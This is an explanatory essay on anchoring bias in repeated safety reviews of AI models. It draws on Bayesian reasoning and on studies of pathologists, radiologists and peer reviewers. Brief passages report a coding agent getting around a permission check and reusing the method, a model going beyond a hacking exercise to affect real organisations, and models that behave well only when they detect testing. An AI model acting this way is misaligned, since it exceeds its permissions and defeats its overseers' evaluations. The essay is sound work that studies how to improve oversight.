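# Anchoring on earlier verdicts when AI models are reassessed for safety

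## What reassessment is and when an earlier verdict should count

Companies that build large AI models judge each one for safety before they release it. Their staff, sometimes with outside testers, check, for example, whether the model would help someone make a weapon and whether it deceives the people it works for. Then they write down a conclusion, such as that the risk is very low or that the model needs extra safeguards. Somebody usually has to judge the model again before long, because the developer has trained it further or connected it to new tools, or because something has gone wrong.

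A reassessment is a new safety review of a model when that model, or the version before it, already has a verdict from a previous review. Reviewers nearly always know the earlier verdict, and this is mostly good, since somebody worked hard to reach it. But they may also stay closer to it than they should, which psychologists call anchoring. Whether anchoring affects the people and software that judge AI models matters for safety, because a reviewer who stays too close to an earlier verdict that a model is safe could leave a dangerous model in use.

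### What sets off a reassessment

One trigger for reassessment is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. According to research surveyed in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning can erode safety behaviour even when nobody intends it.

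A new scaffold is also a reason to reassess a model. The scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. Replacing it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but the whole system may then do things that the earlier reviewers never saw. Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, saves the method as a reusable skill and applies it in later jobs, all without any change to the model. Their notation for the state of a system has separate entries for the hardware, for the parameters, and for the memory, skills, tools and workflows around the model. Strictly speaking, a verdict on one combination of these covers only that combination.

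Incidents in testing or use can also cast doubt on an earlier verdict. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on a hacking exercise it had set for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and in October published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report.

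The last trigger is a new version, which usually brings more training, more capability and some new methods all at once.

An incident provides new evidence about the same model, whereas fine-tuning, a new scaffold or a new version changes the system under review. These changes weaken the earlier verdict even before anyone runs new tests.

In practice, reviewers confuse failures caused by an update with failures that the earlier review missed. If a reviewer finds a bad behaviour in version 2 with a test that nobody ran on version 1, the update may have caused it, but Gong and colleagues point out that the failure may have been there all along. They propose scoring both versions with the same evaluator in the same environment and taking the difference. If the behaviour appears in both, the update didn't cause it and the verdict on version 1 was wrong.

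### Who does the judging

The developer's own staff do most of the reassessment. Anthropic publishes risk reports, long written arguments about how dangerous its current models are. In an early trial of the format, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low, though not fully negligible, risk that its deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Two internal reviewers and an outside evaluator, METR, checked the report.

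METR is a research group funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's access to information varies between reviews. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on extensive non-public data. In that review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed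 the early-warning threshold.

Both reviews began from a document in which the developer had already stated its conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the model Claude Opus 4.6, goes through Anthropic's claims one at a time and marks each "agree", "mostly agree" or "uncertain". This is a sensible way to audit an argument, and METR adds its own measurements. But if anchoring is real, it is also close to the worst order in which to work, because the reviewer sees the verdict before weighing the evidence.

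The third kind of judge is an AI judge, a language model that scores or classifies a model's output or behaviour, often because there is too much of it for people to read. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that Claude reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts when the company searched its records for cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during tests. AI judges also have weaknesses. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across generations of GPT models, cites a finding that surface features of an answer, particularly apologetic wording, can flip a judge's safety preferences by up to 98%.

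### What anchoring is and what only looks like it

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, gives the classic account of anchoring. It describes how people who must estimate a number start from whatever relevant value they have and adjust from there. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that this habit takes little effort and usually works, but leads to predictable errors. Accountants have since included anchoring in their ethics guidance. IFAC, the international federation of the accounting profession, defines it as holding on to the first thing one learns, so that later information is "inadequately assessed", and gives the example of an auditor whose first impression of a client clouds their view of later information.

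The word "inadequately" is important there, because everyone who has learned anything starts from an earlier view, and nobody should call that a bias. In safety reviews, anchoring means giving an earlier number or verdict more weight than its evidence deserves. This definition excludes several things that look much the same from outside.

The most common of them is justified reliance on old evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites experience with earlier Anthropic models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the current ones. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend.) If ten related models turned out well, that is some reason to expect the same of the eleventh, and a reviewer who ignored that record would make the opposite mistake to anchoring. How strong the reason is depends on how similar the models are and on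 whether the earlier reviews would have caught a problem.

Carry-over is the formal reuse of an earlier verdict for a changed or newer model, by rule or by argument. Anthropic argued in its pilot report that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope, as METR (2025) noted in its review. Other industries carry verdicts over by rule. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) mentions the American procedure that lets a new medical device onto the market more easily if it is substantially equivalent to one already there. Carry-over can be a bad idea, but its conditions are stated openly, so outsiders can challenge them, which they cannot do when an earlier verdict influences a reviewer without the reviewer noticing. When METR reviewed the scope of the Opus 4.6 report, for instance,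 it asked Anthropic to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, since safeguards there might be weaker.

Reviewers may also defend their own past work. Someone who signed "very low risk" in February has a reputation to protect in August. Anchoring requires no such motive, since a newcomer with nothing at stake who reads the February report first can still end up too close to its verdict. The two problems need different remedies. A fresh team, meaning reviewers who took no part in the earlier review, has no past work to defend but may well know the old result. Blinded reassessment, in which nobody tells the reviewers the earlier verdict, addresses anchoring itself but is hardly possible for people who wrote that verdict. Organisations do sometimes review the same work twice. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 report and then the 3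 March version, and it also wrote an original and an updated review of Anthropic's section on automated research (METR, 2026). To its credit, it published both reviews each time and explained what had changed.

AI judges may favor models related to them. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) used a Gemini model to grade the answers of several models and checked a sample of 150 with GPT-4o. The two judges agreed exactly on a Claude model. On Gemini 3 Pro, a model related to the Gemini judge, that judge counted 26% of answers as safe, while GPT-4o counted 18%. This cannot be anchoring because the set-up included no earlier verdict, but a reassessment that used the same judge twice would repeat the error and appear to confirm the first result.

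### How far new evidence should move a verdict

To say that someone moved too little, one needs to know how far they should have moved. Probability theory has an answer, Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a serious flaw before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the model has a serious flaw than if it does not. If half of the models with a serious flaw would show some behaviour in a test, but only one in twenty of the others would, that behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 10.

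If an earlier verdict puts the chance of a serious flaw at 5%, the odds are 1 to 19. New evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 19, a chance of about 34%.

A second reviewer sees the same evidence and moves in the right direction, but only half as far. This distance is usually measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because on that scale the multiplication above becomes addition and equal evidence always produces equal steps. Half the step means multiplying the odds by the square root of 10, about 3.16, instead of by 10. This reviewer arrives at odds of roughly 1 to 6, a chance of 14%.

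Suppose the developer has promised to pull any model whose chance of a serious flaw exceeds 25%. The first reviewer pulls it. The second leaves it in use, and can truthfully say that the new evidence almost tripled the estimate. The two would have made the same decision if the threshold had been 10% or 40%, so anchoring changes decisions in cases near the threshold.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) measured something close to a half step in an experiment with 500 people. A computer picked one of two decks of cards with equal chance, and each person saw a single card from it and estimated the probability that it came from a given deck. The researchers varied how strongly the card favored one deck. People adjusted their estimates too little when the evidence was strong and too much when it was very weak, at the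 extreme as if it were twice as strong as it was. The switch came at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

The curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to these answers implies that people given evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 shift their log-odds by about 72% as much as Bayes' rule requires. In the example, that would raise 5% to about 22%, which is also below the threshold. Safety reviews are very different from card experiments, and the subjects all started from even odds, not from 5%. But the pattern also held outside the laboratory, in sports betting and stock-index options, where people have real money at stake.

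A reviewer who underreacts to a damning test result may be misjudging how damning it is rather than anchoring on an earlier verdict. The card players had no earlier verdict, and they still adjusted too little to strong evidence. They overreacted to weak evidence, so a reviewer could also overreact to a single mildly worrying result. This may not hold for several such results together, since Augenblick and colleagues also found that people give too little weight to the number of signals.

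The rule also applies to reassuring evidence. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its verdict on Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a seriously flawed model would have had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident in those weeks, and a sound model no chance. Then the absence of an incident has a likelihood ratio of one half, and a 5% probability of a serious flaw falls to about 2.6%.

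Running the same tests again adds little evidence. Tests that missed a flaw the first time will probably miss it again, so a flawed model that passed once is nearly as likely to pass again as a sound one, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. For example, METR worried in the Opus 4.6 review that a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone. Three clean reports based on the same tests are therefore not much better than one. A reviewer who treats them as three independent verdicts starts with too low an estimate of the risk, even if they read the new evidence correctly.

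Hardly any of these numbers are available in a real review. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the alignment tests. Reviewers write "very low" or "low" rather than giving probabilities, and a likelihood ratio of 10 would be a guess. The formula is more useful in experiments, where the experimenter can fix the strength of the evidence and measure how much people revise their judgments.

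### When the model itself has changed

All this assumed that 5% was still the right starting chance. Suppose instead that the developer has updated the model since the earlier review. The reviewer thinks the update probably didn't change the risk, but sees a 20% chance that it reset the risk to 30%, which might be fair for a model nobody has examined. The starting chance is then 10%, with more of it coming from the possible reset (20% of 30%, or 6 points) than from the old verdict (80% of 5%, or 4 points).

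The same new evidence still has a likelihood ratio of 10, so it now raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9, which is a 53% chance.

| Starting chance | How far the reviewer moves | Result | Over the 25% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (old verdict taken as it stands) | Half the step | 14% | No |
| 5% | 72% of the step, as in the card experiment | 22% | No |
| 5% | Full step | 34% | Yes |
| 10% (allowing for the update) | Half the step | 26% | Yes, just |
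| 10% | 72% of the step | 37% | Yes |
| 10% | Full step | 53% | Yes |

A reviewer can therefore go wrong by giving the new evidence too little weight or by treating the old verdict as if it were about the new model. The second mistake is easier to miss because only the starting assumption is wrong, and every calculation after it is correct.

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have worked on this problem for years, and their results are more pessimistic than intuition suggests. Littlewood and colleagues consider an old system with a known probability p of failing on each demand, and an assessor who has confidence c that its replacement is no worse. Knowing nothing else, the assessor can guarantee only that the replacement's expected probability of failure is at most 1 − c(1 − p). If the old system fails once in a thousand demands and the assessor is 90% confident in the new one,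 the bound is about 10%, a hundred times the old failure rate. The bound is this high because it allows for the possibility that a worse replacement fails on every demand. Nearly all of the 10% comes from doubt about the replacement rather than from the old system's record.

They also show that an assessor who is certain the new system is better can still be too optimistic if the old system's record serves as the prior for the new one. In a made-up example, an old system is equally likely to never fail or to fail once in 100 demands. If the assessor uses those odds for the replacement and it passes 1,000 tests, the expected failure rate drops to about 1 in 2.3 million, because a system that fails once in 100 demands would almost never pass them all. But suppose the replacement is better, and fails once in 1,000 demands in the case where the old system would have failed once in 100. Such a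 system would pass all 1,000 tests more than a third of the time, so passing is much weaker evidence, and the correct expected failure rate is about 1 in 3,700. Misbehavior should likewise be harder to catch in a new AI model that misbehaves less often than its predecessor did.

Moving an unchanged system to a new environment raises the same difficulty. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats both this and replacing a system as "new" situations for the assessor. A new scaffold is arguably an AI model's closest equivalent to a new environment.

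Anthropic and METR had a real dispute of this kind over Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the model was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own. METR, which had confidential information about the training, thought the changes were too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to offer strong assurance. It asked for evidence, such as earlier experiments where changes of that size had left such behaviour much the same. In the terms used here, METR wanted a reason for whatever number replaces the 20%. It considered this a minor issue, though, and agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion on other grounds.

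### What would demonstrate anchoring

An experiment could test for anchoring by giving two groups of reviewers the same file on the same model, but telling one group that the previous review found the risk low and the other that it found the risk high. If the groups then reach different conclusions, the earlier verdict must have influenced them, because the evidence was the same. A third group that hears of no earlier verdict would show whether the reassuring verdict or the alarming one has the larger effect.

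An earlier verdict from a competent team is itself evidence, especially if that team saw things that are missing from the file, so it is reasonable for reviewers to give it some weight. For the test to show anchoring, the file therefore has to contain everything the earlier verdict was based on. Otherwise, the experimenter has to work out how far the verdict should have shifted the reviewers' judgments and show that they shifted further.

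An unchanged verdict doesn't by itself show that a reviewer anchored on the earlier one. The new evidence may have been weak or mixed, or the rating categories may be too coarse to show a change. For example, a reviewer whose estimate rises from 5% to 14% could write "low" both times. A changed verdict doesn't rule out anchoring either. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, reports that Anthropic's rating for misalignment went from "very low" to "low" between its first and second risk reports. The two ratings alone can't show whether the evidence justified that one-step change or called for two steps.

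Nobody seems to have published this test with people who review AI models for safety. A renewed search in December 2026 found only related studies. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies the right question in software instead of people, and reports that earlier scores compromise the independence of AI judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) does study people, who decide which side has won a debate between AI systems, but it varies the rhetoric rather than an earlier verdict. It also includes only debates in which the rhetoric had already worked on an AI judge, so the results cannot show how often the rhetoric would work in general. A direct test would be hard to arrange because few people do this work for a living, many of the files are confidential, and the most experienced reviewers may already know the verdict on any real model an experimenter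 could show them.

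## Experiments in which experts saw an earlier verdict

In their best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of each person, and it stopped at either 10 or 65. The person said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. Although the number was irrelevant to the question, the median estimate was 25 percent among people who had seen 10 and 45 percent among people who had seen 65.

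An earlier safety verdict deserves some weight, as does an earlier diagnosis or review of a scientific paper. Experiments in which experts saw such verdicts are therefore harder to interpret than the wheel-of-fortune experiment, where the number on the wheel carried no information about the answer.

Psychologists have two main explanations for the wheel result. In Tversky and Kahneman's account, people adjust away from the anchor but stop too soon. Mussweiler and Strack (1999) argued in *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* that people first consider whether the anchor might be the right answer, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Someone who has just wondered whether the figure could be 65% is thinking about how many African countries there are, and those thoughts influence the estimate.

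If safety reviewers stop adjusting away from the earlier verdict too soon, giving them more time should help. If the verdict instead leads them to evidence that fits it, they could spend the extra time collecting more of that evidence, and it would be better to assign someone to look for evidence against the verdict.

Neither explanation has done well in recent tests. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, found no signs of selective search in five experiments. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested whether people with less time to adjust end up closer to the anchor. Four studies with 898 people did not confirm this. In two of them, which used unusual ways of answering so that people could respond faster, the anchoring effect itself disappeared. Röseler and colleagues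 would discard the current version of the adjustment model, but they still expect some version of it to work. For now, a remedy for anchoring that relies on either mechanism might not work.

### How well anchoring has replicated

Anchoring is better established than the explanations for it. As part of a large replication project in 2014, Klein and colleagues repeated the estimation task from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995) and found the effect again.

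A recent meta-analysis, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 measured effects, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. In those comparisons, the two groups' answers differed by an average of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large for psychology. If answers follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the high anchor will give a higher answer than a random person who saw the low one about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if anchors had no effect. The gap remained large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

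The results behind this average vary widely, however. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when people had an incentive to be accurate, and when the experimenters used a technique to reduce bias. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the same work, adds that people who know the subject anchor less. It also reports a new study with 1,968 people, in which knowledge again reduced anchoring but incentives did not. People who review AI models know their subject, which should protect them to some extent. But the verdict they see comes from colleagues rather than from a random draw, and anchors that look relevant tend to have a larger effect.

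The early studies may also have exaggerated the size of the effect. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) reviewed 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell something, a field where later studies had found weaker and less consistent effects than the first ones. According to Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic*, newer replications in *Underpowered studies and exaggerated effects* (Li, Weigel and colleagues, 2025) show that the direction of the effect is robust, but its size is often smaller than early studies reported. Safety verdicts are estimates rather than prices, however, and *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) notes that the classic estimation tasks have replicated more consistently than tasks about preferences.

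Some people may be naturally resistant to anchoring, but it would be hard to identify them when hiring reviewers. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* reports that most of the tasks psychologists use to measure individual susceptibility have very low reliability, so a good score reveals little about the person. Warning reviewers about anchoring may not work either. Researchers who repeated an experiment from Epley and Gilovich's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006) found evidence that a warning does not change how far people adjust from a starting number they came up with themselves.

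### Pathologists who read the same slides twice

The closest experiment to a safety reassessment comes from skin pathology, where specialists sort ambiguous material into classes ranked by danger and often give second opinions on a colleague's verdict.

Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, gave each of 149 dermatopathologists a set of 18 skin biopsies to sort into five classes, from benign (class I) to the more advanced invasive melanomas (class V). At least 12 months later, the dermatopathologists read the same slides again. For a random subset of the cases, they also saw a real diagnosis from another dermatopathologist, which the researchers had chosen so that it was always more severe or less severe than the reader's own first diagnosis. For the other cases, the researchers told the reader that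 no earlier diagnosis was available.

The experiment needed those other cases because pathologists often disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* cites a study of 187 pathologists who gave the same diagnosis on a second reading only 67% of the time. Standards also change over longer periods. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists reread cases from 20 years before without knowing the original diagnoses. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions originally classified as atypical moles. A simple count of changed diagnoses would therefore have included many changes unrelated to the colleague's opinion.

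The readers gave 5,322 diagnoses. When they saw a more severe diagnosis, they were 1.52 times as likely to move to a higher class as when they saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). When they saw a less severe one, they were 1.38 times as likely to move to a lower class (1.19 to 1.59). If 20% of readings would have moved up anyway (an invented figure), seeing a more severe diagnosis would raise that to about 30%, changing roughly one reading in ten.

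Elmore told The Hospitalist (2022), a medical news site, that the larger upward effect fits with doctors' fear of missing something. But the two intervals overlap, so the difference between the effects could be chance. The downward effect is more worrying for AI safety because it corresponds to a reviewer seeing that someone else found little risk.

Before the experiment, 31% of the readers had said that earlier diagnoses had no influence on them. A more severe diagnosis made these readers 1.29 times as likely to move up, compared with 1.64 times for readers who admitted to some influence, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups were almost identical in their moves downward. So a safety reviewer's assurance that they have set the earlier verdict aside shouldn't count for much, even if it is sincere.

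Some readers also changed a correct diagnosis (one that matched the consensus of an expert panel) to a wrong one. Seeing a more severe diagnosis made readers 1.96 times as likely to raise the severity of their own if their first reading had been correct, and 1.46 times as likely if it had been wrong.

The experiment's design partly explains this result. The colleague's diagnosis always differed from the reader's first one, so whenever the reader had been right, the colleague was wrong. In ordinary practice, earlier diagnoses are often right, and a reader who gives them some weight will also benefit. Even readers who gave their colleagues' diagnoses the right amount of weight would have shifted towards them in this experiment, and the wrong diagnoses would have misled some of those readers. Elmore and colleagues showed that experts respond to an earlier verdict and don't always notice that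 they do. Testing whether experts respond too much requires measuring their accuracy when earlier verdicts are right about as often as they are in ordinary practice.

### Three readers, separately or in sequence

Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, compared independent and sequential readings of 100 skin lesions, 20 from each of the five classes. In the independent readings, three dermatopathologists read each case without knowing the others' diagnoses. In the sequential readings, the second reader saw the first diagnosis and the third reader saw both. The final diagnosis was the class that at least two readers chose, or the middle of the three choices if they all differed.

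| | One reader | Three blinded readers | Three readers in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis correct | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three chose the same class | – | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three chose the same class, among wrong final diagnoses | – | 19.0% | 29.9% |
| All three chose different classes | – | 9.4% | 4.6% |

Three readers did better than one, and seeing each other's diagnoses made almost no difference to their accuracy. This counts against treating the rereading experiment as proof that earlier verdicts do harm. Presumably the readers who worked in sequence lost some independence but also learned from their colleagues, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

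Readers in sequence agreed more often, including when they were wrong, so their agreement was weaker evidence that a diagnosis was correct. If a hospital re-examined every case on which its three readers disagreed, it would re-examine 81% of the wrong diagnoses with blinded readers but only 70% with readers in sequence. With blinded readers it would also have more cases to go through, about 50% of the total instead of 40%. The third reader in a sequence was more confident after agreeing with both earlier readers, by about half a point on a six-point scale, and Kerr and colleagues saw this tendency even when the shared diagnosis was wrong. Half a point is a bigger difference than it sounds, because the readers hardly used the lower half of the scale.

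One of the 100 cases was an invasive melanoma of the most severe class. Sixteen sequences of readers diagnosed it, and seven ended with a diagnosis of class III or lower. Class III covers severe atypia and melanomas that have not yet spread into deeper skin. In two of the seven, all three readers had agreed on class III.

Successive safety reviews of an AI model usually resemble the sequence, because each team has read the previous report. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, even if each team ran its own new tests.

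However, hiding reviewers' verdicts from one another does not reveal a danger that most of them would miss. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) used separate readings of 240 lesions to estimate the effect of giving every case a blinded second opinion, with a third reader to settle disagreements. Many of the readers were general pathologists without special training in skin. The error rate fell only from 47.9% to 44.8%, and the whole improvement came from readers overrating the danger of fewer harmless or mild lesions. The share that they rated as less dangerous than they were stayed at about 42%.

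### A random number in place of a colleague's estimate

Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, tested 12 radiologists, six of them specialists in mammography, in an experiment closer to the original one with the wheel. Before each mammogram, they showed the radiologists a number between 0 and 100 that a computer had generated at random, and said it was another radiologist's estimate of the percentage chance that the mammogram contained cancer. The radiologists gave an initial estimate, looked at the mammogram for up to 60 seconds, and then gave a final estimate. Half of the mammograms contained cancer.

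The initial estimates followed the random number closely, with a correlation of 0.68. This was reasonable, because the radiologists had no other information yet. But their final estimates bore no relation to whether the mammogram contained cancer. Branch and colleagues measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen cancer case gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the radiologists scored 0.46. In a second study with 15 other radiologists, the AUC was 0.48 with the number and 0.71 without it.

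A rough calculation suggests that about half of the fall from 0.71 to 0.48 came from the radiologists' false belief that the random numbers were a colleague's. An ideal reader who trusted each number completely as a probability and combined it with the image by Bayes' rule would also do badly, because the random numbers add so much noise. Assuming that the image alone supports a score of 0.71, this reader would score about 0.59. The result would be the strongest evidence of anchoring among experts if it could be read literally, as showing that trained radiologists ignored the images because of the numbers.

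The other half could be anchoring, or partly chance. In the first study each radiologist saw only 12 mammograms, so the researchers pooled their answers. They recruited volunteers who had a few minutes to spare at a radiology conference, and they describe the work as a pilot study. Still, the radiologists did no better on the mammograms they could look at for longer, which is relevant to safety reviews.

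### Peer reviewers who knew of a rejection

Reviewing a scientific paper is more like reviewing an AI model than reading a slide is, because the reviewer has to follow a long argument and decide whether the experiments support it.

For *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues recruited master's students, PhD students and recent graduates who hoped to review for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The analysis covers 133 people, each of whom reviewed one of 19 papers. Every paper had a small checklist on its first page. For about half of the reviewers, the checklist included a statement that NeurIPS, a similar conference, had rejected the paper in 2019.

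Those reviewers scored the same papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). They marked down the papers' quality more than their originality, and were just as confident in their scores as the other reviewers. A change of this size can decide whether a competitive conference accepts a paper. At ICML in 2012, papers with an average score of 2.67 out of 4 were six times as likely to be accepted as papers with 2.33, and one reviewer can create that gap by changing a score by one point.

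As with the pathologists, some of the effect may be reasonable. A rejection is evidence about a paper, though not very strong evidence, because earlier experiments found that reviewers of the same paper agree very little. The trial cannot show whether a rejection justifies a loss of 0.78 points. Stelmakh and colleagues also point out that anchoring is only one possible cause. The reviewers may have deferred to people they assumed were more experienced, or expected a weak paper and noticed mainly its weaknesses. The reviewers were also novices, and senior reviewers might behave differently.

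These distinctions matter less for a safety review than for psychology. The reviewers could read the paper itself, yet one line about an earlier verdict changed how good they thought it was.

### Peer reviewers who revised their own scores

Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested whether reviewers stay too close to their own earlier scores. Conferences often let authors reply to reviews, and authors often complain that reviewers then barely change their scores. At NeurIPS in 2016, fewer than 10% of reviews changed in score after the authors replied.

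Anchoring could explain that, but so could unconvincing replies. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues needed a correction that was clearly important and that nobody could hold against the authors. They wrote a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated figure, and had 108 computer scientists, most of them PhD students, review it during half-hour video calls. Half of the reviewers saw the animation, while the others saw only its first frame, in which the paper's method improved a rating from 2.21 to 2.23 on a five-point scale.

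After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter acted surprised that they had not seen an animation and asked them to reload the page. The figure now worked and showed the rating rising to 2.63. The experimenter then invited them to revise their reviews. Without anchoring, their revised scores should match those of the reviewers who saw the animation from the start.

The final scores roughly matched those of the comparison group. The average score for how well the evidence supported the paper's conclusions rose from 1.91 to 2.39 on a four-point scale, against 2.35 in the comparison group. The average overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 on a ten-point scale, against 6.04. Liu and colleagues found no significant evidence of anchoring on either measure.

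The result for the overall score is weak, though. The trial measured anchoring as the probability that a random member of the comparison group gave a higher score than a random member of the revising group, so 50% means no anchoring. For the overall score, the estimate was 59% before anyone revised and 50% afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 61%. The interval includes 59%, the result if no reviewer had changed the overall score, so the trial can't rule out even complete anchoring on that measure. For the evidence score, which is more informative, the estimate fell from 64% to 49%, and the upper limit of the interval was 59%. The reviewers therefore definitely changed their evidence scores, although they may have changed them slightly too little.

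The test was less sensitive than the researchers had planned because scores varied more between reviewers than they had expected from real conference data. Among the 26 reviewers who had little confidence in their own judgment, those who revised their scores ended at an average of 5.62, compared with 6.15 for those who had seen the animation from the start. With 13 people in each group, this difference could easily be chance, but it would be worth testing again because reviewers of AI models often have good reason to be unsure.

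As a group, the revising reviewers ended up close to where they should have been, although more than half of them (28 of 54) changed no score at all. That figure alone would have suggested anchoring.

### Whether another person's verdict counts for more than one's own

These trials seem to suggest that people are more influenced by someone else's earlier verdict than by their own. Pathologists and novice reviewers moved towards a stranger's view, while Liu's reviewers abandoned their own when the facts changed. But the trials differ in other ways that could explain this. Liu's reviewers received a clear correction and could blame a technical fault for their first score, so changing it was not embarrassing. The pathologists had to interpret difficult slides, which leaves much more room for influence.

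Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues compared the two kinds of verdict directly in *Social Influence among Experts*. They asked faculty members at seven American medical schools to score 47 research proposals in a real competition. After scoring, most reviewers saw a range of scores supposedly from other reviewers. The researchers had made up the range so that it lay entirely above or entirely below the reviewer's own score. They used only the original scores to make the awards.

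Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of these cases, and all but one of the changes were towards the invented scores. In a control group of 30 reviews, reviewers were asked to reconsider after seeing only their own score again, and none of them changed it. Reassessments that bring no new information may therefore also fail to change experts' verdicts.

However, reviewers kept their own score more than half of the time, even though several colleagues all appeared to disagree with them in the same direction. Those who changed their score mostly moved it by one point on an eight-point scale. In a simple statistical model, reviewers should nearly always move at least a little towards the others, unless they are far more skilled. Teplitskiy and colleagues therefore conclude that these experts gave too much weight to their own opinions, as novices do in similar experiments. The most highly cited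 scientists were less likely than the rest to change their scores.

Reviewers also lowered very good scores more often (64% of the time) than they raised very bad ones (24%). The same pattern among safety reviewers would be mildly reassuring, because they would be more easily persuaded that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. But the pattern may not carry over, because a bad score for a grant proposal has no consequences for the reviewer, whereas an alarming verdict on an AI model can delay a release.

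No trial has shown reviewers the same earlier verdict and told some that it was their own and others that it was a colleague's. The existing evidence suggests that when experts see a verdict matters at least as much as whose it is. Experts who have recently committed to a view often don't change it when a colleague disagrees, but those who see the colleague's opinion before forming a view are influenced by it. The pathologists belong in the second group, because they are unlikely to have remembered a diagnosis from a year before.

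Both situations occur in AI safety. The team that wrote the last risk report resembles the grant reviewers, and an outside evaluator who starts by reading that report resembles the pathologists.

### From a single slide to a safety file

A safety review of an AI model takes a team weeks and draws on many kinds of evidence, but the experiments give only limited support to the idea that this protects reviewers from anchoring. Stelmakh's reviewers had 15 days to assess one paper, which the researchers later extended by another 16, and the news of a rejection still lowered their scores. They weren't careless either, since their reviews were on average longer than those at the real conference.

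A large amount of evidence should help if the pieces are strong and independent. In the earlier example, the reviewer who moved only half as far as the evidence required ended up at a 14% chance of a serious flaw, too low to pull the model. With a second, independent finding of the same strength, that reviewer reaches 34% and pulls it. Someone who gave both findings their full weight would be at 84% and would also pull the model, so anchoring of this kind delays the right decision but doesn't prevent it.

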